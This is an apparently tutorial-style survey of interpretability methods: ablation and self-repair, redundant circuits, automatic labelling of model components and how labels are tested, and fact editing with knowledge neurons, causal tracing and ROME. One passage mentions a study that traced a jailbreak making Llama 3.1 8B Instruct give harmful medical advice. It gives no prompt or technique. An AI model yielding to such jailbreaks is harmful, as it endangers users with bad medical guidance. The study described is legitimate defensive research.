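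Bushnaq and colleagues' method only partly avoids the choice of a replacement value, although they say it avoids that choice because it ablates weights. A rank-one subcomponent writes its activation times a fixed direction, so switching it off has the same effect as setting its activation to zero. Their partial ablations improve on testing zero alone by covering the whole range between zero and the normal value, but they don't give the average activation special treatment. This could matter for parts like the fourth-layer subcomponent that seems to set the size of other activations.

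### When other parts make up for the loss

Necessity tests, which remove a part of a network to see what it contributed, are often misleading because the effects of other parts change as well. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated an attention layer in a language model, a later attention layer often contributed more, partly replacing the missing one. The other attention layers hardly changed. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts during training, so dropout can't explain the effect.

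*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this effect by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how far that score drops when researchers ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Ablation alone would then underestimate the head's normal contribution by more than half.

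Such compensation can happen in two ways. A backup does little in the intact network and becomes active when the main part is removed. A counterweight is already active and partly cancels the main part, so its effect shrinks when the main part is removed. Suppose a head adds 3 to a score and a later part subtracts a third of whatever the head adds, for a total of 2. Removing the head lowers the total to 0, a drop of 2 rather than 3, because the later part no longer subtracts 1. The smaller drop can look like the work of a backup, even though no part has become more active.

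Researchers have found both backups and counterweights in real models. The later attention layer in *The Hydra Effect* behaves like a backup. Late feedforward layers in the same study act like counterweights, subtracting more when attention adds more and less when researchers ablate the attention layer. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing between two names, ablating the heads that copy the right name makes a backup head more active and weakens some heads that had been lowering that name's score.

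*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this compensation is present before anything is removed, but that researchers have often looked for it only afterward. It measures how the effect of later parts changes as an earlier part moves by different amounts. In the name task, seven heads followed the predicted relationship, and all seven counteracted the earlier part. If that holds more widely, many apparent repairs are part of the normal computation and belong in the circuit. Pruning for a high probability of the right answer will tend to remove them because they lower that probability, which would be another reason why small circuits outperform their models.

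Backups need a different test, because their effect doesn't show while the main part works. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* mentions a method that removes the main parts first and then looks for parts whose ablation has become more damaging. Ablating connections one at a time is much less informative, because a circuit can be necessary as a whole even if no single connection in it is. *Circuit Condensation* further trains several models so that each behaviour depends on fewer connections. In the name task, cutting all the connections of such a circuit reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut alone, compared with 0% in circuits from models without the extra training.

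### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Redundancy also means that pruning can have more than one correct result. In the earlier example y = min(1, a + b), with a = 1 and b = 3, either signal alone is enough to give y = 1. Whichever signal pruning removes first, it has to keep the other. Both possible one-part circuits reproduce the output perfectly, and neither can be pruned further.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternatives in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that never made a mistake. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each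 that fitted all their activations, or about 45,500 in total.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

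Given these counts, perfect sufficiency proves little. Méloux and colleagues completely removed everything outside a circuit, the same test the six-part princess circuit passed. Adversarial ablation might have eliminated many of the 85. But they also tried a stricter approach, in which they started from a proposed algorithm, looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps, and required that changing those neurons have the same effect as changing the steps. For XOR they tested two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. Choosing the smallest explanation didn't single one out either.

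It is less clear whether the many circuits in a language model are different explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again and has to produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the circuits for rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction on equally common tokens also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the extraction method.

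To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow a different rule after each of two cues. Simple ablations confirmed that the models used different parts for the two rules, and the circuits then differed in function as well as structure. This makes the result for copying more convincing, although the tests could still miss differences between token positions or within a single part.

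Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would describe it in the same way, as an audit under the EU's AI Act would require. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings on GPT-2 small and the name task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about its size and which layers mainly produced the behaviour. The statements disagreed for 73.2% of all pairs of circuits. The behaviour was mainly in the early layers in about 48% of the circuits and mainly in the late layers in 44%.

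The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either one. This is partly because the circuits ranged in size from ten connections to 10,000. If a circuit with ten connections lies entirely inside one with 500, the overlap is only 2%, although the two don't contradict each other. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38% of cases, so the method finds something real, but two analysts can't rely on getting the same answer.

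Mahale also reports that the circuits hardly agreed in function, which seems to conflict with Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that circuits were interchangeable. But Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method fixed and changed the tokens, while Mahale changed the method itself, including the replacement values and the measure of success. Miller and colleagues found that changing the ablation can change the task, so some of Mahale's circuits may be correct for different tasks. Both results are also limited to simple tasks, and Mahale's to a single model.

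Several circuits can fit the same behaviour, and whether that matters depends on how people use them. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. For y = min(1, a + b), either one-part circuit predicts the output. But a developer who wants to stop that output has to find both parts, because cutting only one leaves the output at 1.

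## Naming the parts

The parts of a circuit have identifiers such as 3.attn.o:281, which means piece number 281 of the attention output matrix in the fourth layer (the count starts at zero). A list of 150 such codes is hard to read, so researchers give each part a label, a short phrase for what it responds to or does. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 10,000 living subcomponents, too many for a few people to study one by one, so the researchers had another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, write the labels.

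### How a language model writes a label

Bushnaq and colleagues first run the small model on its training text and record where each subcomponent is active, which here means that its causal importance is above 0.1. They choose at most 30 of these places at random and save each one with the 20 tokens on either side. They also record which tokens occur at the active places and which the model predicts there.

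A simple count of these tokens would mostly turn up common words such as "the". One of the rankings therefore uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a token's share of the active places with its share of the text as a whole:

PMI = log₂(share of active places / share of all text)

If "is" makes up 1% of the text but 20% of the active places, its PMI is log₂ 20, or about 4.3.

Gemini then gets a single prompt for each subcomponent. It contains:

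- a short description of the decomposition method
- the subcomponent's place in the network and how often it is active
- the token rankings, both for the text and for the model's predictions
- the examples, with the causal importance and activation at each active place
- an instruction to rely mainly on causal importance, and to treat places with a high activation but a low importance as background

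The prompt also explains how to read the signs of the activations. Reversing both the read and write directions leaves a rank-one matrix unchanged, so the sign of a subcomponent's activation on a single text is arbitrary. But if a subcomponent is positive on one group of texts and negative on another, it may have two separate jobs. Gemini returns an eight-word label and a brief summary of its reasoning.

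The researchers labelled the 10,000 subcomponents that are active most often. The others are active too rarely for anyone to learn much about them from a sample of examples.

Many other projects label a part using the examples that activate it most strongly instead of a random selection. Sharkey and colleagues give several reasons to distrust such labels. People tend to find concepts they already know. Annotators who looked at directions in the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Even arbitrarily chosen directions often yield plausible explanations.

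Randomly selected examples include the weaker cases that the strongest examples leave out, but they can still miss an uncommon use. If a second use accounts for 5% of a subcomponent's activity, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of the 30 examples shows it.

The idea of using one model to label another's parts comes largely from OpenAI's 2023 project on the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In that project, one language model, the explainer, wrote a description of each neuron. Another, the simulator, used the description to predict the neuron's activations, and the accuracy of those predictions was the description's score. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still uses this arrangement, but with small models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the two roles, and with different evidence about each neuron. Other recent projects have replaced the simulator with simpler tests, such as having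 a model pick out the texts that activate a part.

### Where labels go wrong

Some subcomponents are easy to name. In the second layer's attention, k:290 is active only on line breaks and the markers that end a text, and v:42 is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&". Another, v:178, responds to words for positions in time, such as "December" and "2002", and to a lesser extent to words for positions in space, such as "South" and "far".

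In the same layer, q:149 tends to be active on the tokens that immediately follow the first token of a text. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that its automatic label missed this. This is probably because the prompt doesn't state where in a text each example comes from. The only clue is that the excerpts break off early on the left, which a labeller looking for a common theme in the words can easily overlook.

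The label was also inadequate for 2.mlp.down:773, the subcomponent in the princess circuit that helps predict object pronouns. The label doesn't mention pronouns, although the ranking of predicted tokens in Gemini's prompt included relevant evidence.

A polysemantic part may have no adequate eight-word label. One example is 0.mlp.down:3473, the polysemantic subcomponent in the princess circuit's gender pathway. "Female names" would seem a perfect label to someone who studied only the princess prompt, but a label that also covered the subcomponent's other contexts, some of them apparently scientific, might be too vague to predict anything.

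The right label also depends on what "active" means. The attention subcomponent q:308 has a high activation on most forms of "to be", but the model usually depends on it only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there". "Forms of 'to be'" is therefore a fair label for the inputs q:308 responds to, but a poor guide to when the model depends on it.

q:308 and its partner k:218, which responds to the word "it", link a verb to an earlier "it" even when that "it" is in a different sentence and has nothing to do with the verb. Calling the pair a detector for "it is" would therefore overstate how much grammar this mechanism captures.

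### What activates a part and what the part does

Most of the labels so far describe what activates a part. A label can also describe what the part does to the output, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend giving both. For example, two neurons might both activate on "Dallas", but one makes "Austin" more likely as the next word and the other makes it less likely. Someone who saw only the texts that activate them would give them the same name.

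A researcher can quickly estimate a part's effect by multiplying its write direction by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores. This gives a list of the tokens that the part makes more or less likely. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this method captures only the direct effect on the output. The list can be meaningless if the part works by changing what later layers do.

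ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues published in April 2026, measures both sides for each neuron in a circuit. It starts from the neurons that RelP, their method of scoring parts, selects in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For a neuron with activation *a*, it then calculates two lists of numbers:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to candidate j = a × ∂yⱼ/∂a

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i in the prompt, and yⱼ is the model's score for candidate j as the next token. The first list shows which words in the prompt activated the neuron. The second shows which candidates' scores the neuron raises or lowers. If the neuron's activation is 2 and the gradients of the scores for "Austin" and "Houston" are 0.3 and −0.1, its contributions are 0.6 and −0.2. Unlike the quick estimate, these contributions include effects that pass through later layers.

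To test whether the extra work was worthwhile, the researchers took 128 random neurons from each layer and found the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributes most to a predicted token is at an earlier position than the one where the model makes the prediction. A label based on the words right around a neuron's activity can therefore miss both what activated the neuron and what it affects.

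ADAG labels the two lists separately. For the input side, a fine-tuned model with eight billion weights receives the prompts with the most influential tokens marked and generates a description. For the output side, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 generates a description from the contributions, given on a scale from −10 to 10. A simulator scores several candidate descriptions, and the program keeps the best one for each side. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then combines the two descriptions into a summary that is easier to read.

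### One name for several parts

Even with good labels, a circuit of several hundred parts is hard to follow, so researchers look for groups of parts that can share a name. Bushnaq and colleagues also group subcomponents because each one lies within a single weight matrix, while the mechanisms they are looking for, called components, may span several.

They group subcomponents by the principle of minimum description length, which favours the grouping that allows the shortest description of what the model uses. For every token in a dataset, the description has to list the groups that matter and then spell out the matrices in each of them. Listing one of k groups takes log₂ k bits, and each rank-one piece adds a cost α, which the researcher chooses:

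cost = sum over all groups of s × (log₂ k + α × r)

Here s is the number of tokens on which the group matters, and r is the number of pieces in it. A group matters on a token when at least one of its pieces has a causal importance above 0.01. Putting two pieces in one group saves bits when both matter, because the description lists one group instead of two. But when only one matters, the description has to include the other as well.

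Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so listing one takes 10 bits. Two of the groups contain one piece each. Each piece matters on 100 tokens, and both matter on 80 tokens, so there are 120 tokens on which at least one of them matters.

| | Groups listed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | 200 | 200 × (10 + α) = 2,000 + 200α |
| Merged | 120 | 120 × (10 + 2α) = 1,200 + 240α |

Merging is cheaper if α is below 20. (It also reduces the number of groups to 1,023, which hardly changes the 10 bits.) For two pieces that matter equally often, Bushnaq and colleagues give the general condition as:

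α < c / (1 − c) × log₂(k) / 2

The share c is the proportion of one piece's tokens on which the other matters too. With c = 0.8 and k = 1,024, the limit is 4 × 5 = 20, as in the table. With c = 0.5 it is only 5. (The condition follows if a merged group matters whenever either piece does. The paper's formula for the change in cost instead uses a count of the tokens on which both matter, which appears to be a mistake.)

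The program starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, trying to minimize a score. It usually picks one of the mergers that give the lowest scores, with some randomness so that an early choice doesn't leave it with a poor grouping. It continues until one group is left, then returns to the grouping it had when further merging stopped lowering the score.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the resulting groups, because most single subcomponents were already easy enough to interpret. They also didn't tune α carefully. A more basic limitation is that the method groups subcomponents based only on whether they matter on the same token. In the princess circuit, the value subcomponent that reads the gender signal acts at "princess", while the output subcomponent that uses it acts at "lost". On this prompt the method would have no basis for grouping them, although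 they are successive steps in one pathway.

ADAG groups neurons by their roles instead. It compares the input attributions of two neurons and gets a similarity *a*, then compares their output contributions and gets a similarity *b*. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons respond to the same words (*a* = 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (*b* = −0.8), then *b* becomes 0 and so does the combined similarity. An ordinary average of 0.9 and 0 would be 0.45, which might be enough to put them in the same group. On prompts about state capitals, with 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. The researchers still have to choose the number of groups by hand.

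A third approach leaves the grouping to a language model. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) work with transcoder features from Google's Gemma-2-2B. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini first describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. It then uses these descriptions to group the 50 most influential features and names the groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and finally merges groups with the same meaning and drops irrelevant ones.

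This method can take the prompt into account. For a question about Dallas, according to the instructions, features for neighbouring southern states might form one group, while Texas should have its own. But the model receives only descriptions, with no information about which layer or token a feature belongs to, or which features influence which. It may therefore group two features with similar descriptions even if they belong to different steps of the computation.

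### What the tests of a label measure

Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers in this field have too often treated hypotheses about parts as conclusions. A label is a hypothesis, and it should lead to correct predictions about the network.

#### Predicting the activity

The most detailed test uses the simulator, which takes a label and some text and predicts a number for every token. ADAG scores these predictions by their correlation with the real values, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Predictions need a correlation above 0.71 to account for more than half of the variance, a threshold that only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons met in 2023.

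A label's predictions can correlate highly with a part's activations without explaining why some activations are larger than others. Suppose a part has activations of 8, 0, 0 and 4 on four tokens, and the label leads to predictions of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is about 0.90, but the label doesn't explain why the first activation is twice as large as the last.

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's labels with human ones for eight groups of neurons involved in questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The table shows the correlations for four of the groups and the average for all eight:

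| Group | Input label, human | Input label, ADAG | Output label, human | Output label, ADAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Say "Austin" | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The automatic labels are about as good as the human ones for the input side and better for the output side. However, ADAG keeps the candidate label with the highest correlation, which is the same measure the comparison uses. Human annotators presumably had no such advantage. The scores also come from prompts about capitals, so a neuron labeled "Texas" could have quite different uses in other texts.

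ADAG's scores have another problem, because the simulator has to predict attributions rather than activations. If the attributions are misleading, a label can predict them well and still describe the neuron badly. Sharkey and colleagues mention a 2018 study which found that some gradient-based methods produce attributions that don't depend on the model or on the process that generated the data. That result concerned other methods, but it shows why ADAG's attributions need to be checked separately.

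#### Picking out the right examples

It is easier to recognise the texts that activate a part than to predict a number for every token. Patel and colleagues use two tests of this kind for their groups of features. In one, a language model sees the description of a group and ten descriptions of single features, and has to find the one feature that belongs to the group. In the other, it sees ten texts and has to find the five that activate a feature in the group. They ran both tests on 15 circuits that people had already annotated:

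| Groups made by | Correct feature found | Correct texts found |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, from the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, from all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random selection | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| (Guessing) | 10% | 50% |

The random groups score above chance on both tests, and more than twice as high as chance on the first, even though their features have nothing in particular in common. This is presumably because the model writes each group's description from the descriptions of its members, so it includes some details of the right answer. The random groups are therefore a fairer baseline than chance for judging the other scores.

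The results on the first test look better than they are. Both the group's description and the ten candidates come from a language model, and nothing in the test depends on how the features behave. If GPT-5 mini misdescribed every sport feature as a music feature, the group "music" would still pass. The wrong answers also come from features that the program left ungrouped. When the program considers all the features, those left over are probably the least relevant to the prompt, which could explain part of the rise to 93.4%.

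The second test uses texts that activate the features, and the automatic groups score about the same as the human-made ones. The language model also wrote new descriptions for the human-made groups, so this test compares the groups rather than their names.

In the second test, the part is active in half of the texts, but in ordinary text most parts are inactive most of the time. Suppose a part is active in 20 of 1,000 passages, and a judge using its label correctly classifies 82% of both the active and the inactive passages. The judge will find about 16 of the 20 active passages but will also wrongly pick about 176 of the other 980, so only about one in twelve of its picks will be right. A label can therefore score well on a balanced test and still be much too broad.

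#### Finding the intruder

The intruder test doesn't need labels. A language model acts as the judge and has to find the odd one out, which guessing achieves 20% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues chose intruders from parts that are active about equally often, so that the judge couldn't succeed just by spotting an unusual kind of text.

Their subcomponents did much better on this test when the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. They defend the cutoff by pointing out that the model predicts text almost equally well without the subcomponents below it, with the loss rising only from 2.94 to 2.95. The labelling procedure uses the same cutoff, so the labels don't describe these weak cases either.

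The test measures whether the examples have something recognisable in common. A part with two jobs can still do well if one of them is rare. If 90% of its activity belongs to the main job, four random examples will all come from that job about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A part such as q:149 may fail even though it does something definite, because texts that share only a position have no common theme. A part that passes may still have the wrong label, since the judge never sees the label.

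#### Changing the part

None of these tests shows whether the model uses a part in the way the label suggests. To find out, researchers have to change the part and see what happens. For 100 questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues took the group of features that stood for the state or country in the question, such as Texas, and either set its activity to zero or doubled it. Setting it to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely, whether or not the model had initially answered correctly.

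The experiment shows that the group helps to produce the answer. It is weaker evidence for the name "Texas", because amplifying any group that favours "Austin", even one that only stands for "say Austin", should raise the probability of that answer. Replacing the activity of the Texas group with that of a group for California would be a more specific test. If the names are right, the answer should change to "Sacramento".

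An intervention can also leave part of a label untested, because the researcher measures its effect only on certain outputs, for certain prompts. Switching off 0.mlp.down:3473 on the princess prompt could confirm that it helps to predict "her", but would not test its role in scientific texts.

### Describing a whole circuit automatically

Patel and colleagues report that a researcher may need one to two hours to annotate a single circuit. Their program costs about 5 cents for a circuit of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. At these prices, researchers can look at far more circuits than they could annotate by hand.

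For the 100 questions about capitals, the right intermediate step was known in advance. It was a US state for half of the questions and a country for the other half. The program found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but the program failed to group them. In the third, the pruned circuit contained no such features.

Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on the same kind of question and again found groups for the city, the state and the capital. They also applied it to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, which made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice. ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for this behaviour, and changing their activations influenced the advice. This was a harder task than the capitals question, because there was no agreed account of the circuit to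 compare the results with.

Questions about capitals suit automatic labels because each step corresponds to a familiar name. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found that their program's labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. They attribute this sort of failure to the limited evidence the program is given. A person interpreting a circuit also looks at the prompt and the surrounding features, and often works backwards from the output.

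They also used the program to search for circuits worth studying. It annotated the model's predictions for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, another language model rated how interesting each circuit was, and the researchers looked at the ten that remained after filtering. They considered two of these interesting. In one, the model predicted "Fork" as the continuation of "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Groups of features for rivers and streams were active, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

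Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning to name a river. The labels fit that idea, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model has learned that roads in such sentences usually follow rivers and that "Fork" is a likely word in that context. One way to start telling the two explanations apart would be to suppress the river features only while the model predicts "Fork", then check whether it still goes on to name a river.

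## Testing an account by editing the weights

Suppose a researcher has labelled a subcomponent "predicts object pronouns after verbs". If the label is right, changing the subcomponent's weights should change the network's predictions of those pronouns and little else. An edit can test more than ablation does, because ablation only removes or weakens a part, while an edit can give it something new to do, and the researcher then has to predict a specific new output.

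The researcher then has to measure the intended effect, the side effects on similar cases and the side effects everywhere else. If an edit is meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should answer "Rome" however the question is worded, still place the Louvre in Paris, and make the same predictions as before on text about cooking. The check on similar cases is the easiest to forget. Without it, a researcher could miss that the edited model places every landmark in Rome, because the model would still pass the first test and would look almost undamaged on ordinary text, where landmarks are rare.

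It also helps to make the same edit elsewhere in the network. If the edit works equally well there, its success at the original location is not evidence that the researcher had found the right place.

### A short history: facts as memories, 2020 to 2022

Most experiments of this kind have edited facts, and they build on a particular view of the feedforward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer as:

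FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is one neuron's read direction, called a key, and the matching row of V is its write direction, called a value. These are different from the keys and values in attention. The layer compares the incoming signal x with every key, and the better the match, the more of that key's value it adds to its output. On this view, a key detects a pattern in the text, and its value contributes to the prediction of what comes next.

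To see what activates the keys, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model. For each one, they collected the 25 pieces of text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

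The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed the key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the first ten layers, there were almost no matches.

The same study gives reasons not to expect one memory per fact. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. A typical text activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. Even so, the key-value view has lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and rates these memories almost as interpretable as learned features.

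#### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons associated with single facts. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron with integrated gradients. This method moves one neuron at a time from zero to its actual activation to estimate the effect of ablating it. Some high-scoring neurons might deal with grammar or particular words, so the researchers kept only those that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact.

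"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. That number partly reflects the paper's settings, because it adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average was between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

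Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The knowledge neurons therefore matter, but a 29% reduction takes a probability of 0.60 only to about 0.43, so other parts of the network must provide much of the support for the answer.

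The researchers then edited each neuron's outgoing weights by subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new answer's. BERT's answer changed for 48.5% of the facts, and for 34.4% it changed to the intended answer. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons changed 4.7% of the answers, never to the intended one. The choice of neurons therefore mattered, although about two-thirds of the edits to the selected neurons failed to produce the intended answer.

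In another test, they tried to erase whole relations by setting the outgoing weights of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Perplexity rose from 58 to 140 for people's places of work, and from 138 to 152 for other relations. The damage was similarly selective for three other relations. For people's citizenship, however, perplexity rose only from 28 to 38, so saying the edit erased that relation would overstate the result.

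#### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, moved from neurons to whole layers. Their method for finding a fact, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the program saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
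3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corrupted run but puts back the saved activation at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Tracing is activation patching into a corrupted run, so it tests only whether an activation can restore the answer.

The researchers traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The largest early effect was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feedforward outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feedforward layers retrieve what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention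 later carries the result to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

#### The rank-one update

Causal tracing locates activations. To test whether the weights that produce those activations store the fact, Meng and colleagues edited the weights with a method they call Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the second feedforward matrix W of one layer as a memory that returns Wk when the neurons' activations form the vector k.

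ROME first needs a key k\* that stands for the subject. The program runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text and averages the neurons' activations at the name's last token. It then uses optimisation to find a value v\*, an output vector that makes the rest of the model give the new answer. A second term in the optimisation keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" stable, so that the Space Needle remains a tower wherever it stands. Finally, the program changes the matrix:

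Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The added matrix is rank-one. It multiplies Λ by the dot product of the layer's input with C⁻¹k\*, and adds the result to the layer's output. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys the layer usually receives.

We can try this on the matrix from the beginning, W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. It turns the key k\* = (1, 1) into (3, 3), but we want (5, 3) instead. If all directions are equally common, we can leave C out of the formula. The missing output is (2, 0), and the dot product of k\* with itself is 2, so Λ = (2, 0)/2 = (1, 0). The update adds [[1, 1], [0, 0]] to W, which gives Ŵ = [[3, 2], [1, 2]].

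| Key | Output of W | Output of Ŵ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (5, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

The edit doesn't change the output for the key (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1), but it does change the output for (1, 0), which partly overlaps with (1, 1). C reduces such unwanted changes where they would matter most. If ordinary text produces much larger values in the first position, so that C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], the update becomes [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]]. The key (1, 1) still gives (5, 3), but the output for (1, 0) shifts by only 0.4.

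ROME uses optimisation to find a vector that produces the new answer, then updates the layer to output that vector when the subject appears. It can do this without finding or decoding the old fact.

#### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. The first two results columns in the table give the share of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column covers similar subjects, for which the old answer is still true and should stay more probable.

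| Edit | Original prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three measures: changing the answer to the original question, changing the answer when the question was rephrased, and preserving answers about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly only on similar subjects, while the limited version answered the original question very well but did poorly on rephrasings. Editing knowledge neurons was hardly better than doing nothing, although Dai and colleagues had developed that method for a different kind of model.

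ROME changes only the association from a subject to an answer, which is narrower than what people would call changing a fact. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with "the Space Needle", because the reverse statement needs its own edit.

The researchers also tried edits at different layers and tokens. On average, edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest early effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

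### Where a fact seems to be and where to edit it

An average can hide a mismatch in individual cases, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completes correctly. Tracing put many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to edit every fact at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and measured success as a share of the possible improvement:

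rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Both probabilities are for the false target answer. If an edit raises that answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a stronger tracing effect at a given layer should be easier to rewrite by editing that layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

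These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the poor results at the last layer. This objection applies less to another set of experiments, in which Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer predicted 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much of it for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held for rephrased prompts, similar subjects, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

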